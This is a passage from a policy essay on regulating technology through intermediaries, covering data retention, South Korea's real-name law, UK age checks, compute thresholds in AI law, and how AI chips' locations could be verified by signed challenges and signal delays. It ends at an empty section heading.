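The European Commission has been preparing a new EU law. It planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June, but González Vidal and Mildebrath found in July that it had not published the results. Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention, Children's Rights* reported that EU justice ministers discussed the forthcoming proposal that month. Most member states want common rules, as do many companies, which now face different rules in each country. Telecoms companies have also asked to be compensated for the cost.

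The evidence that retention solves crimes is weaker than one would expect after twenty years. The European Commission (2025) states that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, but this includes evidence that companies would have kept anyway. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, report that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for it. This hinders investigations, but it does not show how many cases keeping the data longer would have solved.

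### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea measured the effects of a rule that, from July 2007, required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The rule first applied to sites with over 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000. Sites usually verified users by checking the resident registration number that every Korean has. People could still post under a nickname, but the site kept their real identity, and the police or a victim of defamation could ask for it.

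The law's main purpose was to reduce abusive comments. These fell from 13.9% of all comments in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to Korea Communications Commission figures reported by the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*. Daegon Cho's *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011) found a significant fall in abusive language across comments as a whole. So the law may well have had some effect, but a smaller one than its supporters had hoped for. Most people who wrote abuse apparently did not expect anyone to look them up, and penalties deter less when people think they are unlikely to be caught.

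In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers, which are much harder to change than a password. Korean websites had collected registration numbers for their own purposes before 2007, so the law was only partly responsible for this risk, but it gave the largest sites a legal reason to keep collecting them.

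The rule also had an obvious gap. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying its users, but Koreans could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings.

South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down on 23 August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. The rule also discouraged lawful speech and put everyone who posted at risk of having their personal data leaked. The judges pointed out that the authorities could usually trace offenders by IP address, which was less intrusive than adding a second tracing system for every user.

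### Age checks

Age checks need much less information than a real-name rule. Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" checks. A visitor might show their face to a camera for an age estimate, upload a photo of an identity document or use a credit card. The duty also applies to foreign sites with British users. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a site blocked.

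Ofcom reported at the end of 2025 that the ten most popular pornography sites in the UK had all introduced age checks. It fined AVS Group £1 million for running 18 smaller sites without proper age checks.

Traffic figures are harder to interpret. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said in October 2025 that the site's British traffic had fallen by 77%, while Ofcom said visits to all pornography sites had fallen by almost a third. The difference suggests that many people went to other sites, including some without checks. Viewing probably fell by even less than Ofcom's figure, because some people began using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British visitor appear to be in another country by sending their traffic through a server there.

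Ofcom's figures show that daily use of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 650,000 people before the deadline to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Some of these people wanted a VPN for other reasons. Their numbers are modest compared with the roughly 14 million British adults who Ofcom estimates watch pornography online, and most users, like Lessig's cows, seem not to have gone around the barrier. The figures do not show how many of the people who got around the checks were children, which is what matters most for this law.

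American states had passed similar laws earlier. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in those states with the levels they would have expected without the laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that did not rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits, but the pattern matches the displacement that Lessig predicted.

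In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3. The majority treated age verification as an ordinary way of enforcing an age limit, which is close to the weakening of speech protections that Lessig feared.

Identity data leaked here as well. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. Some users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. A system that needs only one fact, such as a user's age, can still leave copies of identity documents in storage unless the company or its contractor deletes them.

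Some states have now turned to app stores, an even smaller group of intermediaries. In March 2025 Utah became the first to require them to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent for minors. Texas passed a similar law, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. The judge compared it to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed.

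A California law, signed in October 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, requires operating system makers such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device. Apps then receive only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. This is close to the minimal ID Lessig wanted, except that nobody has to verify the age a parent enters.

### Why some mandates lasted

CALEA survived because it applied to a small number of companies with physical networks in the country, and their customers could not easily get a phone line without the wiretap function. Customers could avoid Clipper by not buying it, and Korean users could move to YouTube. The strength of a mandate on an intermediary therefore depends on how hard it is for users to switch to another one, and CALEA affects wiretap targets only to the extent that they still use ordinary phone calls.

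That does not explain why the Data Retention Directive failed, since few Europeans could escape it. It failed because it required companies to keep records on everyone, whether or not they were suspected of anything, and did not limit access to those records well enough. The Korean rule had the same weakness, and the government could show little benefit to justify it. CALEA also changes the network for everyone, but the police need legal authority before they intercept a particular person's calls. It is too early to call the British age checks a success. They affect millions of people who are not suspected of anything, so their future probably depends on how little information companies keep and whether fewer children see pornography.

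Security failures do not explain which requirements lasted. Governments kept interception systems even though these suffered some of the most serious breaches. Most of the harm fell on the people whose calls and records the intruders obtained, who had no say in the design.

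## Why computing power suits this approach to AI

The wiretap rules for American phone networks lasted partly because they applied to a few companies whose customers could not easily go elsewhere. AI developers also have few alternatives, because very few companies can make the chips they depend on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this helps make compute the easiest input to AI for a government to regulate.

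Developers also need data, algorithms (the methods and code they use for training) and skilled people. The 19 authors, several of them from OpenAI, used their own judgement to rate these inputs and the resulting trained model on four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
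| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

### Large, scarce and countable

Compute is *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which need a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a few disks. For example, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, according to Sastry and colleagues. A company needs permits and a power connection to build a cluster like that.

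There are limits to what outsiders can learn from the building, though. Most large data centres mainly do ordinary computing, and satellite images do not show who is training a model inside. A regulator needs the operator's records to find that out. A determined developer could also put a data centre underground, although the authors knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

*Excludability* means that the owner of a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone who wants computing power has to buy or rent chips, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once. Published data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, because people can copy them easily and removing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA.

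Compute is also *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. Datasets can be measured too, but their size reveals little about their quality. Talent is even harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers. A free country also has much less right to monitor researchers than to monitor goods.

### The companies at the narrow points

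The fourth property is the concentration of the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues identify four stages that one or a few companies dominate:

- **Chipmaking machines.** ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
- **Manufacturing.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest.
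- **Design.** Nvidia, in the United States, had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to sources from 2021 and 2023.
- **Cloud computing.** Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

The market share figures are a few years old, but competitors can't enter these markets quickly. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could make advanced chips without it, though considerably less efficiently.

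Concentration makes the other three properties more useful. A government could start counting the world's advanced AI chips from TSMC's output, whereas nobody could compile a similar count of datasets. But Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the industry may become less concentrated before new hardware controls can be developed and widely adopted.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

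Sastry and colleagues suggest three uses for these properties. The first is *visibility*, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could estimate this from public information about who owns many chips, require companies to report large training runs, or join an international register of chips.

*Allocation* means influencing who gets compute and for what. A government might subsidise it for universities or defensive research, or restrict its supply in order to slow AI development overall. *Enforcement* means responding when someone breaks a rule, for instance by cutting off a developer's access to chips. More speculative proposals would make it physically difficult to link too many chips together, or require several parties to approve a risky training run.

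Visibility and enforcement correspond fairly closely to Lessig's two steps. Allocation is more like his market constraint, and some of it requires no tracing, since a government can buy chips for universities without knowing what anyone else is doing. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these policies are desirable, and they say some still need fundamental research.

### How to count compute

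Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation of the total:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training data. To predict a token, the software uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

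Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With twice as many parameters and the same data, it would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The same total can also be estimated from the hardware. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of this speed. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time the chip performs

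10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 3,200 of these chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. This lets a regulator compare what a developer reports about its model with how many chips it rented and for how long.

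The calculation also shows that a run of 10^25 FLOP is easy to miss from outside. With the same power use per chip as Amazon's cluster, 3,200 chips would draw about 4 megawatts, while the largest data centres draw more than 100. The developer could halve that draw by using half as many chips for twice as long. A regulator will probably hear of such a run only if the developer or a cloud provider reports it.

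### How thresholds create legal duties

Several laws impose extra requirements on some developers based on training compute. The chip numbers here use the same assumptions as the example.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | 32 | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | 3,200 | Applies since August 2025 |
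| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 32,000 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 32,000 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 32,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU's lower threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with the same compute is outside the definition. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

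The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

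A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

California's threshold is ten times as high. It includes computing power used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training that developers do after the main run (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

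New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

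Compute still determines which models count as frontier models. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts for officials, and renew it every two years. This resembles a vehicle register, but it lists companies rather than individual chips.

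The federal government had used the same number earlier. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which lasted only 15 months, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example running at full speed.

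Ansari points out that the EU's rules and the American order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that neither created an independent technical way to check them. California's law at least requires a state department to review the law's definitions each year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

### Compute as a measure of danger

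A threshold can be easy to apply and still identify the wrong models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Better data and training methods let developers achieve more with less compute. One of her examples is Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters that did much worse than an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

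That comparison is weaker than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a very large dataset can use a lot of compute. But Hooker's broader point holds, and she adds that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below the thresholds. She proposes a threshold that changes each year based on the models developers release, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

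Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk but think Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use a threshold as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, and evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. Evaluations are better evidence of danger, but they are difficult and require an existing model. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and its cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works.

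This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, since a provider in the EU can contest the classification. It is less convincing for dangerous models that the filter misses, because although the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, it must first learn some other way that the model is dangerous.

The right threshold is also still guesswork. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them specify thresholds above which they would prohibit training, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

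Any fixed threshold will also cover more models as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them would exceed 10^26. Regulators might raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, but Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, because the same capability then takes less compute.

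### Compute that the thresholds leave out

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or generate many answers and pick the best. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks this *inference* compute could make the whole approach fail. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference compute could perform like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP (10^24 × 10^(4 × 0.7) = 10^26.8). Its training compute would still be below every threshold for systemic or catastrophic risk in the table.

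Ord acknowledged that many techniques stop helping well before that point, but he expected developers to push the limit further. He also saw a serious problem with including inference in thresholds, because the total would then depend on how people use a model. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

Lawmakers have not solved this problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold and the revoked American order do not address inference. California and New York improve on counting only the main training run by including reinforcement learning, but they do not count the compute that customers use afterwards.

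The objection weakens the case for training thresholds much more than the case for regulating chips. Using 10,000 times the normal compute for many customers also takes a great many chips, and somebody has to own them. However, Ord points out that developers can spread inference across several data centres more easily than training, so the largest centres become a less reliable guide to who has the most capable AI.

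### How well compute fits Lessig's argument

The AI chip industry suits Lessig's two-step even better than the telephone companies he described did, because so few firms control it. Customers avoided the Clipper chip, but AI developers can't compete without advanced chips. Most users also can't alter a chip the way programmers can alter open code. The loss of privacy is much easier to justify than it was under Europe's data retention rules, which covered practically everyone, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP affects only a small number of companies.

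The companies are in several countries, however, so the United States has to persuade the Netherlands and Taiwan to cooperate if it wants to control ASML and TSMC. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expected many governments to resist an American-led system. France's AI Commission had already complained that Biden's order would strengthen American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. Each time the United States uses its position, it gives other countries more reason to build their own supply chains.

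Compute also provides only part of the information that Lessig's regulator needs. A total in FLOP shows how large a training run was, but not who the developer is, where the run took place, or whether the model is meant for medicine or cyberattacks. Learning the purpose would require much closer monitoring of what the chips do, which Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist in order to protect their secrets.

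Computing power suits this approach least once a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models and algorithms as equally hard to detect. They estimate that running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, and anyone who obtains the model's files can copy them. Regulating computing power is therefore most useful for supervising the companies that train the largest models, and gives a government much less control over people who download or steal a model and run it themselves.

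## How an AI chip can show its identity and location

To supervise AI companies through their chips, a government has to know where the chips are after the sale, but an export licence records only where they were meant to go. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a way to check. A digital signature identifies the chip, and the time the chip takes to reply to a message limits how far it can be from the sender.

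### Challenge and response

The identity check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique private key inside each chip and enters the matching public key in a register. The register also records who bought the chip and where they say it is.
2. A verifier, such as a government agency or the manufacturer, sends the chip a *challenge*, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
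3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The verifier tests the signature against the public key in the register and looks up who should have the chip and where.

The number has to be new each time, or somebody could record a valid reply, move the chip and play the recording back. A valid signature therefore shows that the sender had access to that chip's private key after the challenge went out. It does not show where the chip is, what it is computing or whether the registered owner still has it. The link to a responsible person is only as reliable as the register, as with a licence plate.

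Mobile phones already work somewhat like this. Each phone sends the network a unique number when it connects, and the network can turn away phones reported stolen. But a phone is of little use without a network, whereas an AI chip can keep computing without ever responding to a verifier.

Current chips have much of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's H100 has a "root of trust", a protected part of the chip that lets it attest to its own state. Brass and Aarne expected that an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would probably be enough to add location checks. But there is no central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose creating one, because BIS's licence applications and export filings show total shipments, not which chips are at a site today. The register could cover chips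 resold abroad only if foreign governments and resellers cooperated.

AI chips also usually can't run the whole exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles it. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, says that this processor should only pass on messages the AI chip has signed. If the processor could copy the chip's signing key or use it remotely, the signature would no longer show that the chip was in that server.

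### From delay to distance

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), and no signal is faster. A challenge and its reply have to travel out and back, so

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 100 km in optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed.

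Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore. A trusted server there, called a *landmark*, sends a challenge and gets a valid reply 3 ms later. The chip is at most 3 × 150 = 450 km away, or 300 km if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take more than 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in Guangzhou.

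A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 40 ms shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark, and a circle with that radius around Singapore includes nearly all of China. The chip could be in Guangzhou, or next door to the landmark on a badly congested network. The owner can also enlarge the circle by delaying replies on purpose, but cannot shrink it by replying early, because the chip cannot sign a number it has not yet received. Brass and Aarne therefore suggest a hard time limit. A reply within the limit would confirm that the chip is in an allowed location, but a later reply would not show whether it is.

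GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which the location-technology company published with an advocacy group to support a bill of that name, states that the laws of physics prevent anyone from faking a shorter distance. This is true only if the verifier calculates distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. Internet traffic is usually much slower, so many systems estimate distance from typical delays instead. Under the unsigned plan, landmarks would measure the delays between one another and draw a curve that covers about 95% of the results. This produces smaller, more useful circles, but a chip with an unusually direct private connection could appear closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre can also fail, because radio and laser links can be faster.

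### Why honest owners can fail the check

The safest calculation, which assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, also causes the most false alarms. Brass and Aarne give an example using real internet delays to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km and does not rule out China. But at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,370 km from Osaka, so the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. Based on some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought the vacuum calculation might fail to clear honest owners' chips more than half the time.

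Several things slow down the internet:

- **Detours.** Brass and Aarne describe data that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, by way of Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.
- **Poor connections between networks.** They found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far.
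- **Local equipment.** *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research that found about 5 ms of extra delay at the edge of the network. If this is part of the round trip, it adds 500 km to the distance calculated for fibre.

A verifier can remove some of this by repeating the measurement. The unsigned plan would typically use the fastest of 20 replies, because congestion can only add time, and would flag a chip only if its results looked suspicious for hours or days. Repetition does not help if the cable route is always indirect. The verifier then needs a landmark closer to the chip, which would be in Tokyo in Brass and Aarne's example.

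Signing also takes time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a full attestation of a server processor and an Nvidia H200 at 1.16 seconds on average. If a verifier included that in the round trip, the distance limit would be about 174,000 km, several times the Earth's circumference. Subtracting the average would still leave a run-to-run variation of about 31 ms, equivalent to more than 4,600 km. The verifier therefore has to establish the chip's identity first and then time much shorter messages. Those messages also have to come from the chip itself, because otherwise a computer near the landmark could answer them while the chip signed the challenge from another country.

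### What more landmarks add

One quick reply to one landmark is enough to show that a chip is near it. With several landmarks, the chip must be inside all of their circles, an area usually much smaller than any one circle. The chip also has more chances to get a quick reply to at least one landmark, and the system still works if one server fails.

Brass and Aarne distinguish between confirming that a chip is outside forbidden countries and finding a chip that could be anywhere, which is harder to do and easier to sabotage. They cite a 2010 experiment in which selective delays moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Adding delay is much less useful against a verifier that accepts only quick replies to nearby landmarks.

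Brass and Aarne thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for export controls, most of them near restricted countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is still cheap compared with the value of the chips.

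The check reveals little about the owner, since it gives an approximate location and no information about the data on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip with suitable security hardware could time the signals itself and report only that it was in an allowed area. Lessig's minimal ID likewise reveals only the fact that needs checking.

### Tests on real chips

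Transformer reported in 2025 that a demonstration with H100 chips had used rented Google servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" and add that Nvidia has since confirmed it is developing location software on the same principle. The demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can take part in such a check, but it gives little evidence of how often the check would be right.

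Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, provide better evidence on accuracy. They rented Nvidia chips from cloud providers and tested whether the machines were where the providers claimed. In one run they measured delays between a machine and 30 reference points around the world. Each delay set a maximum distance between the machine and a reference point, and the smallest of these was 3,168 km. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik, which remained as possible as the claimed site in Sofia.

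They then used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices with published locations. For a server with a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, results from 169 devices placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which means the server was at most 79 km away at the speed of light in fibre. For a server with an older V100, results from 167 devices also ruled out all 11 false locations but placed the machine only within 270 km of its claimed site, because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

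This is impressive for a public network not built for the purpose. However, for the B200, the devices timed a connection to the server, not a signed reply from the AI chip. The researchers identified the chips separately, from small differences in how quickly parts of each chip reach its memory. They also did not test a provider that was trying to deceive them.

Studies of ordinary computers have found similar accuracy. The unsigned plan cites errors of around 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That is easily accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Guangzhou, but not Gdansk in Poland from Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 km apart. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 ms using the fibre calculation, or within 0.67 ms using the vacuum one. The fastest reply in the B200 test would have met the 1 ms limit but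 not the 0.67 ms limit.

The biggest gap is the lack of testing against people who are trying to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to run such a test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The company will build the system, and the institute will plan attacks on it without showing the company those plans. One target is to detect unauthorised movement of the chips. The company and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

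### GPS, internet addresses and inspections

Other methods are more precise or need less new technology, but each has a serious weakness.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | Position to within about 3–100 m | Cheap to fake, and signals rarely reach chips indoors |
| IP address | Rough location of the internet connection | A VPN or proxy can hide the real location |
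| Signal delay | Maximum distance from a landmark, often tens or hundreds of kilometres | Needs nearby landmarks and a secure key |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Expensive, and the owner can stage it |
| Video inspection | The same, if the video is genuine | AI can generate a false video feed |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can produce particular chips quickly | Needs a register and trained staff abroad |

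GPS is the obvious choice for locating a phone, but its civilian signals are unencrypted and can be faked. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built a device to do this for about $200, and others who used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Signals that receivers can authenticate would help, but data centres would have to install antennas to receive them.

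Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start work without any new chip technology. However, inspectors need physical access to the data centre, and owners can deceive them. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and used non-working replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment runs. A signed reply from a chip that the inspector has just seen switched on would be stronger evidence than a sticker.

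Chips can also be moved after an honest inspection. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used thousands of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed inspection in data centres elsewhere. According to that report, people then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Regular delay checks could have revealed the move when the chips stopped responding.

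Sampling makes physical checks cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. If 10% of a large customer's chips are missing, a random request for 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1% are missing, BIS would have to request about 300 for a 95% chance. The deadline has to be short, or a smuggler could bring a requested chip back in time.

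These requests would not disrupt data centres much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The greater burden would be on embassies, which would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

Avellar and Grunewald would combine these methods, running delay checks all the time and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This makes sense because the methods fail in different ways. An owner can't use a false video feed to hide a chip's slow replies, or a fast internet connection to avoid handing the chip over.

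### Copied keys, silent chips and unreliable landmarks

The most serious technical weakness is that someone might copy a chip's private key. A decoy at the declared location could then sign challenges while the real chip worked elsewhere, and both the signature and the delay would look right. Copying the key requires physical access to the chip and specialised laboratory equipment, and since every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one. Random return requests are a good countermeasure, because whoever runs the decoy would not have the real chip there to send back. Manufacturers can also put the key in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has tried.

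Another countermeasure identifies the chip by tiny manufacturing differences that are much harder to copy than a key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and recorded the order in which they succeeded. The order differs between chips and changes with a random number that the verifier sends, so an old answer can't be reused. They tested 24 H200 chips, with two random numbers and ten runs for each. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

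That is a small sample, and Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds. Making it 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km even if signals travel only at fibre speed. For now the method looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity than for measuring its distance.

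A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond. This includes chips in shipping crates and warehouses, so delay checks cannot detect diversion before a chip is first installed. The verifier can set a deadline for the first response and require owners to report when they sell, retire or disconnect a chip. An unexplained failure to respond is then a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling, because chips also break. Some data centres are isolated from the internet for security, so they would need inspections instead.

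The landmarks can be wrong too. In the B200 test, one of the 169 devices reported a reply faster than light could have travelled from its registered location. The device was evidently somewhere else, so the researchers discarded its result. An attacker who moved or took control of a landmark could deliberately cause the same kind of error. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which false reports from a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

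GeoComply's solution is to have landmarks regularly measure their distances from one another to detect any that have moved. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a way to combine measurements that works even when some landmarks are dishonest. Such methods need enough honest landmarks near the chip to contradict the dishonest ones. Brass and Aarne warn that landmarks inside a hostile country would give more precise results there but would be easier for its government to tamper with. For export controls, a verifier can mostly do without landmarks in such countries, because it only has to confirm that chips are still in the countries where they are allowed.

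## How chip tracking becomes compulsory

A location check works only if the chip's owner connects the chip and lets it respond. Honest owners gain little from doing so and smugglers have strong reasons to refuse, so someone has to require it as a condition of having the chip. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to run software that reports where their chips are. On 8 December, US congressional negotiators released a defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported AI chips.

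### The bill of May 2025

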